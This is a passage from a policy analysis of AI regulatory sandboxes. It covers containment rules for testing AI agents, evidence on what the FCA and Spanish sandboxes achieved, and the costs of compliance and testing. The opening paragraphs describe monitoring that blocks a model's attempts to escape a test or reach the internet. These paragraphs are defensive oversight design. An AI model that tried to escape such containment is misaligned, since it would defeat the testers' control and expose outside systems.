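A containment rule should require testers to block all outside connections by default and to check the block from inside the test environment before each series of runs. Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not contain it. The July failure began with a misunderstanding between two companies, so one named person should be responsible for the check, even if a partner built the test.

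The rule should also require monitoring that can stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. No detector catches everything, so testers should also search the records of finished runs within days. If they find that a model has reached an outside system, the rule should require them to tell that system's owner and the authority within days.

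Cutting off the internet makes tests less realistic, which matters for an agent whose job is to use websites. Testers can restore some realism with copies of real sites. If they still need live access, they can open it in stages, as in a trial on people. At first, the agent might be allowed only to read a short list of sites whose owners have agreed, and later to submit forms to test accounts on those sites. It should get wider access only after a set number of runs without a breach, and even 300 such runs would not rule out a breach rate of 1 in 100.

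These duties should depend on what the system can do during the test. A CV-screening tool that scores stored applications on an isolated computer needs little beyond ordinary data security, while an agent that can run code or send messages needs the full set of duties, even if its developer never plans to sell it.

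## Judging what sandboxes have achieved

More than 50 countries have copied the FCA's financial sandbox, mostly without good evidence of what it achieves. Authorities usually hope that sandboxes will make systems safer, help firms enter the market lawfully and sooner, improve the rules, and pass lessons on to firms that don't take part. Each aim needs its own evidence, and the easiest evidence to collect tends to prove little.

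| Aim | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safer systems | Independent tests find fewer faults in participants' products than in similar products | A provider fixed a fault during the project |
| Faster lawful entry | Similar firms outside take longer to pass the same checks | Participants launched quickly |
| Better rules | The authority changed a rule because of something a project revealed | The authority published a list of lessons |
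| Lessons for outsiders | Other firms use the findings and make fewer mistakes | The findings are on a website |

The best statistical studies mainly measure something else, which is how much money participants raise from investors.

### Capital and survival in the UK financial sandbox

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the first five groups to enter the FCA's sandbox, from 2016 to 2019. The FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applications. Excluding large companies and firms with incomplete records left 56 firms to analyse.

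The groups entered the sandbox at different dates, so the researchers could compare firms already in it with firms that would enter later. The FCA had chosen all of them, so differences between accepted and rejected firms do not affect the comparison. After entry, a firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. The researchers also estimate that the amount raised grew by 15%, or about $700,000.

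The 15% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the unit of currency. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logs. With this method, a firm that goes from nothing to $1 million gains 0.69 in logs if amounts are in millions of dollars, but 13.8 if they are in dollars. A separate model of the untransformed amounts also found a significant increase, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

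To compare survival rates, the researchers matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms outside the sandbox that were similar in age, industry, location and business status and had chief executives of the same gender. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the others.

### Why the regulator's choices make the effect hard to read

The FCA selects firms that offer a genuine innovation and have a well-developed plan to test it, and such firms might do better even without the sandbox. Suppose 100 firms apply, 50 of them strong with an 80% chance of surviving and 50 weak with a 50% chance. The regulator admits 35 strong firms and 5 weak ones, and the sandbox has no effect. About 76% of the participants will survive, compared with 58% of the rejected firms, a slightly larger gap than the one Cornelli and colleagues found.

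Matching firms by age and industry doesn't solve this, because databases don't record how good a product is. The FCA also keeps the names of rejected applicants private, so the researchers couldn't compare them with the accepted firms or rule out that some were among the 158 outsiders.

Comparing earlier with later entrants is a better method, but a firm may apply just when its product is ready, which is also when investors become interested. The researchers therefore checked for links between entry dates and firms' characteristics, and found few. Funding began to rise soon after entry, not before it, and the effect faded after about two years. Participants also gained more from foreign and first-time investors, which suggests that the sandbox reassured people who knew little about the firm.

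Cornelli and colleagues still warn that firms did not enter the sandbox at random. Investors may also have taken reassurance simply from the FCA's decision to accept a firm, in which case they would have paid more for the same product.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, were less positive about the same sandbox. Participants had more employees than matched firms outside it and were more likely to raise money, but they did no better after entry than before. In a sample of 38 participants, firms raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards. The researchers concluded that the sandbox did more to select good companies than to improve them.

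The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Because there are so few firms, the 95% interval around Hellmann and colleagues' estimate runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6, which includes the 3.1-point rise in the other study. A modest effect on fundraising is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on the method.

Evidence on speed is thinner. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) repeats a claim that the FCA's sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40% compared with the regulator's usual process. Each participant has a case officer to help with the paperwork, so the sandbox probably saves some time. But firms with a well-developed plan might also have got through the usual process faster than average.

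### Spain's pilot

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox. The call for applications came in December 2024 and work started in April 2025, according to a guide from AESIA (2025), the country's AI supervisory agency. The organisers chose 12 high-risk systems from 41 proposals, though the government later put the number of applications at 44. The pilot closed on 12 June 2026, and 11 systems completed it (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox*, 2026).

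The systems came from six sectors, including employment and biometrics. Companies received training, adapted their systems and went through a simulated conformity assessment, and 40 outside experts were available to advise them. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) lists robustness, error rates, demographic bias, documentation and human oversight among the things tested.

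The main product is a set of 16 public guides. Two introduce the AI Act, 13 cover technical requirements such as accuracy and risk management, and one is a checklist. They are not binding, and AESIA plans to revise them as standards appear. A provider of a CV-screening tool still has no harmonised standard for accuracy, so a guide that companies have tried is useful even though following it gives no presumption of conformity. AESIA says the guides were helping participants, but that is the organiser's own judgement.

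Outsiders can't tell whether the systems became more accurate or less biased, because the ministry and AESIA describe the tests without giving results. They also don't explain why one system dropped out. A bill that the Spanish government approved in May 2026 would allow more sandboxes and require authorities responsible for fundamental rights to take part. That would change how sandboxes work, but it would not correct a requirement that a pilot had shown to be bad.

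### Data protection sandboxes in the UK and Norway

The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the UK and Norway had AI sandboxes before the AI Act existed. Because data protection regulators ran them, these sandboxes dealt mainly with the lawful use of personal data.

In 2019 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office chose ten projects from 64 applications for a sandbox trial of about a year. Not all of the projects involved AI. One participant, Onfido, which checks people's identity by comparing a photograph of their face with an official document, used the sandbox to work on bias in its face recognition. The regulator published reports on completed projects.

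Norway's Data Protection Authority took four of 25 applicants into the first round of its sandbox in 2021. Projects lasted a few months and ended with a public report. In one, the welfare agency NAV wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. According to the report, NAV had a legal basis for using such predictions to support decisions, but it was less clear that it could use people's records to develop the model.

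That is a good result for a sandbox, even though the agency did not get simple permission to go ahead. It identified a specific gap in the law that legislators could fix, and other public bodies could read the reasoning before starting similar projects. But neither programme's reports can show whether participants' systems treated people better than similar systems outside the sandbox.

### The AI Airlock

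The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), launched the AI Airlock in 2024. It selected five technologies for a pilot that ended in spring 2025, and seven for a second round later that year. The Airlock is meant to find problems in how device rules apply to AI, such as how to monitor a product that can change after launch. It has mainly produced findings for regulators and developers, and taking part does not amount to approval.

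On 23 November 2026 the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service, opened a sandbox round on mental health. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to help with their mental health or general wellbeing. Medical device rules may cover a chatbot if it has a medical purpose but not otherwise, so similar products could face very different requirements.

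The round was still at the application stage when the agencies announced it, so it has no results yet. It would be most useful if it produced a clear test for when a chatbot counts as a medical device, and a minimum standard of evidence for chatbots that do. The agencies could then check whether developers outside the Airlock apply the test correctly.

### How many EU countries have a working AI sandbox

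The latest published count, from May 2026, is one working AI sandbox in the 27 member states. Ahern's earlier count, which the European Parliamentary Research Service dates to August 2025, was also one, in Spain. At that time five other countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced plans.

The Future of Life Institute, however, described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025. The lists may differ because some count any sandbox that accepts AI projects, while others count only those that test systems against the AI Act.

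The current number could be zero, because Spain's pilot closed in June and AESIA was still planning new calls. It could be more than one if other countries have since opened sandboxes, which they must do by August 2027.

The count leaves out some preparatory work. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says the country simulated a sandbox with two medical AI systems between May 2025 and March 2026 and published a guide to the requirements for such devices. The EU-funded EUSAIR project, whose pilot with an Italian start-up is described earlier, had room for up to 90 cases.

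### Few places, and regulators with a stake in success

The most obvious criticism is that sandboxes help very few firms. Ahern cites World Bank findings that they use a lot of resources on a few selected firms, while simpler advice services can help many more small firms sooner. If all 27 member states ran a pilot the size of Spain's, only 324 systems would take part. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) warns that authorities short of staff and expertise may have to admit fewer projects and give them less guidance. It recommends that countries pool their resources in joint sandboxes.

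Defenders of sandboxes can answer that the lessons spread to other firms. Hellmann and colleagues describe a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA to let investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the regulator to accept the same method. The researchers also found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. This is encouraging, but the sandbox may not be the cause, since a promising industry may attract both sandbox applicants and other start-ups.

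Critics cited by The Regulatory Review say small firms may also struggle with the application and the supervision. But among firms that got into the UK sandbox, Cornelli and colleagues found that the younger and smaller ones gained the most funding. They also found that firms whose chief executive already knew financial law gained less, which suggests that advice helps most when firms can't easily get it elsewhere.

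The charge that regulators end up promoting the firms they supervise is harder to answer. The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts, and investors may treat acceptance as an endorsement. Spain's government presented diplomas to the providers of the 11 systems that finished, and a customer could easily mistake a diploma for a certificate of compliance. Public praise also makes it more awkward for an authority to act against a product later, which is another reason to keep the sandbox team separate from the inspectors. A rule against using participation in advertising would also help.

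Secrecy makes both problems worse, because outsiders can't learn from a project or check whether the regulator was too generous. CIPL recommends using sandbox findings to improve guidance and decide where regulators should intervene next. Spain's guides show that an authority can publish practical lessons without exposing trade secrets. It could also release anonymous test results, such as how many of the 12 systems had a bias problem at the start and how many still had it at the end.

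### Whether people are harmed less

No study has measured whether sandboxes reduce harm to the people who use AI systems or are subject to their decisions. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to evaluate the effect on consumers, and Hellmann and colleagues measured company size, fundraising and new start-ups. A firm that sells a harmful product can do well on these measures. No one has shown that AI sandboxes get compliant products to market sooner than ordinary legal advice would.

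A lottery would be the fairest way to find out what a sandbox achieves. When more suitable projects apply than the sandbox can take, the authority could draw lots among them and follow both the projects admitted and those left out. Because chance would decide who got in, the regulator's skill at picking good firms could not explain a difference between the two groups.

One country's sandbox would be too small for this. A study needs about 150 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 75% against 60% at the 5% significance level. Serious incidents are rarer, so studying them requires a far larger sample. If the sandbox halved the share of products with a serious incident from 4% to 2%, the study would need more than 1,100 products in each group to have the same chance of detecting the change.

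Test results are a more practical measure than recorded disasters, which few products have, because every product's miss rate can be measured. An independent tester could run the same new tests on products from both groups shortly before launch, without knowing which had been in a sandbox. For hiring tools, the tests could cover the miss rate and the impact ratio.

Authorities in several countries would have to agree on the tests and pool their results. The recommendation that member states agreed on 4 December 2026 encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times. Most EU sandboxes have yet to open, so authorities can still build in a lottery and common tests. Finding a fair comparison group would be much harder after they have chosen participants.

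## Working out the cost of testing and of a sandbox

A legislator choosing between self-declaration, outside assessment and a sandbox needs to know what each one costs and who pays. There are four costs to count separately. For the CV-screening tool, the provider's one-off work includes writing its quality procedures and its first technical file. Its recurring work includes repeating tests, keeping records and monitoring the tool after launch. The authority pays officials, lawyers and testers. The fourth cost is delay, because the provider goes on paying its staff while it waits to sell.

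### What a provider spends

The best-known estimates for the EU AI Act come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led for the European Commission. The researchers costed five planned requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. They took a typical system worth €170,000, listed the tasks and multiplied the hours by an hourly wage of €32. The 343 hours of labour came to about €11,000 a year. A part-time employee, security tests and extra data added €18,300. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value.

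That figure is for a company that does none of this work already. After allowing for work companies would do anyway, the researchers put the average for 2025 at €18,629, or 11%. An outside assessment of one product would cost another €23,000, or €16,800 if the product already needed an assessment under a different law.

A quality management system costs much more. The study's one-off costs for a company with 100 employees and one product group as follows:

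| One-off cost in euros | Company with no quality system | Company upgrading an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Quality procedures, training and paperwork | 84,900–164,900 | 9,650 |
| Information security procedures | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Outside audits of both | 65,100–97,650 | 65,100–97,650 |
| Documentation and outside review of one product | 13,000–37,500 | 13,000–37,500 |
| Total | 193,000–330,050 | 117,750–174,800 |

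Upkeep adds €71,400 a year, made up of €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for a full-time employee. The study counts the full amount for both kinds of company, although it acknowledges that a company with an existing system already pays for the employee.

The provider of the CV tool assesses itself, so it can leave out the outside audits and product review. On the study's figures, it would spend roughly €125,000 to €225,000 without a quality system and €50,000 to €70,000 with one. Small and medium-sized firms may now spend less, because the European Parliament and Council have let all of them meet some quality-system duties in a simplified way, which only the very smallest firms could do before. How much they save depends on guidelines the Commission must write.

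All these quality-system figures build on estimates from one expert at Philips, who described a company launching a medical device. Of 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop, six found his estimates the most realistic. Most experts at the workshop also thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and some expected testing to cost more because there were no common methods. The figures exclude legal advice and the cost of delay. They are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a company new to regulation.

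### How €29,277 became €31 billion

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a report for the Center for Data Innovation, Mueller (2021) concluded that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Both the cost figure and the study became part of the political argument over the law.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that Mueller had probably multiplied the study's 17% by the highest forecast for all AI investment in the EU. The arithmetic fits, since that forecast totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025 and 17.2% of it is €31.3 billion. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and companies already do some of the work. With both corrections, the same forecast gives a cost of €2.4 billion over the five years, or €4.4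 billion if every high-risk system also goes to an outside assessor.

CEPS is right about the error, but the corrected total depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of AI systems are high-risk. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which would give €1.2 billion to €3.6 billion, excluding the cost of outside assessment. The appliedAI Initiative's review put the share at 18% or more. Nobody could check the totals against actual costs by 2025 because the duties had not begun.

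The dispute over small firms is less one-sided. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller warned that a typical small or mid-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS objected that he had probably just added the highest set-up cost to the yearly upkeep. But Renda and colleagues did the same sum themselves, giving a highest first-year cost of €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no quality system.

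Mueller applied the figure too widely. According to Tech Monitor, his report used it for businesses with up to 50 employees, for which the study's maximum was €319,000. In addition, the duty to have a quality system falls on providers, so an employer that only buys the CV tool would not pay for one.

The Commission left the cost of quality systems out of its own impact assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Commission explained that most companies making AI already had such systems, so including the cost would be "misleading". Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, therefore advise readers to treat the Commission's assessment and the CEPS study as separate sources, which they say Mueller failed to do.

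The Commission also told Tech Monitor that companies already pay to make their products accurate. Mueller answered that this would undermine the need for the law, and the Commission replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. The Commission's argument is stronger. A testing law can be worth having even if it costs careful companies little, because most of the extra cost falls on companies that would otherwise have skipped the tests.

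### The savings from the 2026 amendments

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI would save €297 million to €433 million a year. About €223 million of that would come from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, which has little to do with testing. Simpler documents for small mid-cap companies would save €2.5 million, and ending registration for exempted systems would save €148,500.

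Postponing the high-risk duties until standards were ready accounted for €68 million to €204 million. The Commission assumed that working without standards raises costs by 34%, a figure from a survey with 44 responses. Of those who answered the question, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The average comes to 34% only if those 40% are counted as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a figure, the average is about 57%.

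That error makes the saving look too small, but the Commission also made it look too large by counting the postponement as a yearly saving, when a sixteen-month delay saves money only once. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, providers will face the extra cost then.

The estimate doesn't describe the law as passed, either, because legislators kept registration for exempted systems and a lighter duty on staff training. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* said the projected savings came from an "overly simplistic, one-sided calculation" and doubted that many of the proposed changes would reduce costs. The criticism seems fair, since the Commission gave the savings in euros but described the delay in protecting people's rights only in words.

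### What an assessor charges

BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists actual prices for outside assessment. BSI is a British certification company that was then still working towards designation as a notified body under the AI Act. It charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality system and €4,356 a day to examine technical documents, data and models. These rates are roughly 50% higher than the figures of about €1,550 and €3,000 that Renda and colleagues had assumed, partly because of inflation.

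Suppose the provider of the stadium face recognition system has one site and needs five days of each kind of work:

| Item | Cost in euros |
|---|---|
| Application fee, non-refundable | 6,535 |
| Quality system, 5 days | 11,950 |
| Documents, data and models, 5 days | 21,780 |
| First annual fee, with 5 hours of support | 2,720 |
| Total | 42,985 |

A small company gets a 15% discount and pays about €36,500. The number of days affects the total more than the discount does. The study's lowest estimate for auditing a new quality system implies 21 days, which would raise the total before the discount to about €81,000. A provider can reduce the number of days billed by submitting complete documents, because BSI charges for the time it spends asking for more evidence.

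Industry estimates are higher still. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts annual costs at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The association represents companies that would pay these costs. The certification cost also wouldn't apply to most hiring tools, because their providers don't need a certificate.

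### What the authority spends and who pays

The Commission expected to need three full-time staff for an EU-level sandbox and 50 to enforce the rules for the systems under the AI Office. It counted at least 230 such systems, plus up to 100 built into large platforms. At €60,000 a year for each staff member, the sandbox team would cost €180,000 a year in salaries. This figure excludes computing, outside experts and the time of other regulators.

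Checking every product before sale takes far more people. The European Medicines Agency, which Renda and colleagues examined, had 869 employees and a budget of €358 million in 2020. About 86% of its funding came from fees and charges, mostly paid by the companies whose medicines it assesses. A legislator who wants premarket approval for AI would need to plan for an agency closer to that size, though medicines and software need different tests.

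For sandboxes, the European Commission set out fee rules in its draft regulation:

- Small and medium-sized firms take part free of charge. An authority may still recover exceptional costs, meaning those beyond what it could reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. It must warn participants of this before they start and send a detailed invoice.
- Larger companies may have to pay a fee proportionate to the costs incurred. The authority must publish its fees when applications open.
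- Providers without an office or branch in the EU must pay a fee and appoint a representative there.

If the plan for a small firm's CV tool allows five days of testing, but the testers need fifteen because the firm keeps changing it, the authority could charge for the other ten. That gives the firm a reason to finish the tool before testing starts. But a start-up can't budget for an open-ended bill, so the plan should set a maximum charge.

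For third-party assessments under the AI Office, Article 75(1e) makes the provider pay the notified body. If a provider breaks the rules, Article 75a also lets the AI Office reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement in that case, including staff. Companies that comply don't pay for these investigations, so an authority still needs a regular budget for periods when it finds few violations.

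### An illustrative sandbox budget

A simple formula helps an authority see what drives its costs:

*annual cost = F + N × (m × w + t)*

*F* is the fixed cost, which includes management, legal advice, secure computers and selecting applicants. *N* is the number of participants, *m* is the number of staff-months each participant needs, *w* is the cost of a staff-month, and *t* is the cost of technical tests per participant.

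Take invented values of €600,000 for *F*, 10 participants, 8 staff-months each at €8,000, and €20,000 of testing. Each participant adds €84,000, so the total is €1.44 million, or €144,000 per participant. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change from the starting values | Annual cost | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|
| None | €1.44 million | €144,000 |
| 5 participants | €1.02 million | €204,000 |
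| 20 participants | €2.28 million | €114,000 |
| 4 staff-months each | €1.12 million | €112,000 |
| 16 staff-months each | €2.08 million | €208,000 |
| Fixed cost of €1.2 million | €2.04 million | €204,000 |

A larger sandbox spreads the fixed cost over more participants, but the cost per participant cannot fall below €84,000 unless each project takes less work. Narrowing each sandbox plan, for instance to one legal question, may therefore save more than admitting more companies.

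Published figures can replace two of the invented inputs. At the Commission's figure of €60,000 a year, a staff-month costs €5,000, and at BSI's rate, five days of technical assessment cost €21,780. With these figures, the total falls to about €1.22 million, or €122,000 per participant. The lower salary may be unrealistic, because it works out at €30 an hour, less than the wage experts had already called too low for AI specialists.

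The formula also gives the number of staff an authority needs. Ten projects a year at 8 staff-months each take 80 staff-months, or nearly seven full-time employees. The three people planned for the EU-level sandbox could handle four or five such projects a year. If they took on 12, as Spain did, each project would get three staff-months. Outside experts, like those in Spain's pilot, could do the remaining work, but the budget would have to include their fees.

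Selecting projects also takes staff time. Spain received 41 proposals, and if reviewing each one takes three working days, that many would take about half of one person's working year before any project starts.

Fees from large companies would cover only part of the budget, and taxpayers would probably pay for most of it. If three of the ten participants are large and each pays the full average of €144,000, they contribute 30% of the total. If they pay only the €84,000 that each project adds, they contribute 17.5%. The draft doesn't make clear which of these "costs incurred" means. Few companies may want to pay €144,000 for a sandbox that gives them no presumption of conformity, when BSI might assess a product for a third of that.

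### When testing is worth the money

Testing before launch pays if its expected benefit is greater than its cost:

*chance of a serious defect × chance of catching it × harm avoided > cost of testing + cost of delay*

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the CV tool has a serious defect, the test would catch it 60% of the time, and catching it would avoid €2 million of harm. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.60 × €2 million, or €120,000.

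Suppose the test costs €30,000 and the provider loses €30,000 of profit for each month of delay. A two-month delay brings the total cost to €90,000, so testing pays. It breaks even at three months and loses money at four. Under the draft rules, a sandbox authority may take three months to answer an application, so a slow decision could use up the whole benefit if the provider had no other work to finish while it waited.

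The cost of delay is hard to estimate because it depends on what customers do. If they buy from a competitor, the provider loses the profit for good. It loses little more than interest if they wait, although a start-up may run out of cash first. BSI's price list hints at what predictable timing is worth. A "dedicated" review of technical documents, which makes the schedule easier to plan, costs €10,925 a day, two and a half times the standard rate. Delay can also hurt the public, for example when patients have to wait for stroke-detection software that works well.

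The result depends heavily on the uncertain inputs. In the next table, each row except the last changes one input and keeps the other two at their starting values.

| Input | Low value | Benefit | High value | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious defect | 2% | €24,000 | 20% | €240,000 |
| Chance of catching it | 30% | €60,000 | 90% | €180,000 |
| Harm avoided | €0.5 million | €30,000 | €10 million | €600,000 |
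| All three together | | €3,000 | | €1.8 million |

The highest estimate of the benefit is 600 times the lowest. Anyone who wants a particular answer can get it from assumptions that sound reasonable, so an impact assessment should include the whole range.

Evidence can narrow the range for some of the inputs. Of the 950 AI medical devices in the study of recalls described earlier, 60, or about 6%, had at least one recall. Using 6% instead of 10% as the chance of a serious defect lowers the benefit to about €72,000. But those devices had already passed a review, and some recalls concerned minor faults, so the figure is only a rough guide for an untested hiring tool.

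The chance of catching a defect depends partly on how much the tester spends. In the study of clinical risk models mentioned earlier, a fairness audit with 500 people in each group had a 9% chance of detecting a true gap, compared with 73% for an audit with 8,000 in each group. If the CV tool's defect were a gap of that kind, the benefit would be €18,000 with the small sample and €146,000 with the large one, so a cheap test can be worse value than an expensive one.

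A full calculation would also count false alarms. If 90% of tools are sound, the test wrongly fails 5% of those, and each mistake costs the provider €200,000, the expected loss per tool tested is 0.90 × 0.05 × €200,000, or €9,000.

With the starting values, the illustrative sandbox costs €144,000 per participant and avoids €120,000 of harm. It would be worthwhile only if it produced other benefits, such as lessons for other providers, worth at least €24,000 per project, or more if it delayed the launch. An authority that keeps its exit reports secret loses much of that value.

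The provider's calculation is different because applicants suffer most of the harm. If the provider expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, testing is worth €12,000 to it. It would then be rational to skip a €90,000 test, even though society would gain €30,000 from it. This is a strong economic argument for making testing a legal duty.

### Why harms to rights resist pricing

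An economist could estimate the harm from a biased hiring tool in euros. Suppose an interview gives an applicant a one-in-ten chance of a job worth €5,000 more to them than their next-best option, so that losing an interview costs them €500 on average. In the earlier example based on GPT-3.5-turbo's results, applicants with distinctively Black names got about 21,000 fewer interviews per million applications, which would cost them €10.5 million in total.

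That sum measures only lost income, which is just part of the wrong. It makes discrimination against a well-paid lawyer seem worse than the same discrimination against a cleaner, because the lawyer loses more money. It also counts a job that goes to someone else as a gain for that person. If that gain equalled the rejected applicant's loss, the calculated harm to society would be close to zero, even though the employer had treated thousands of people unfairly because of their race.

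Adding up gains and losses also conflicts with how discrimination law works. An employer can't defend a racist rule by showing that it saved more money than the rejected applicants lost. Some harms have no obvious price, such as the humiliation of unequal treatment or the loss of trust when people suspect that applying is pointless.

Working out how large the harm would have to be to justify testing is more honest than putting a price on it. With a 10% chance of a defect, a 60% chance of catching it and costs of €90,000, testing breaks even if catching the defect avoids €1.5 million of harm. If the defect would affect 3,000 applicants, that is €500 per applicant. Legislators can then openly debate whether protecting one person from unfair treatment is worth €500. Where the law already forbids the treatment, they have in effect answered that question, and cost should mainly guide the choice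 between tests that are good enough to detect it.
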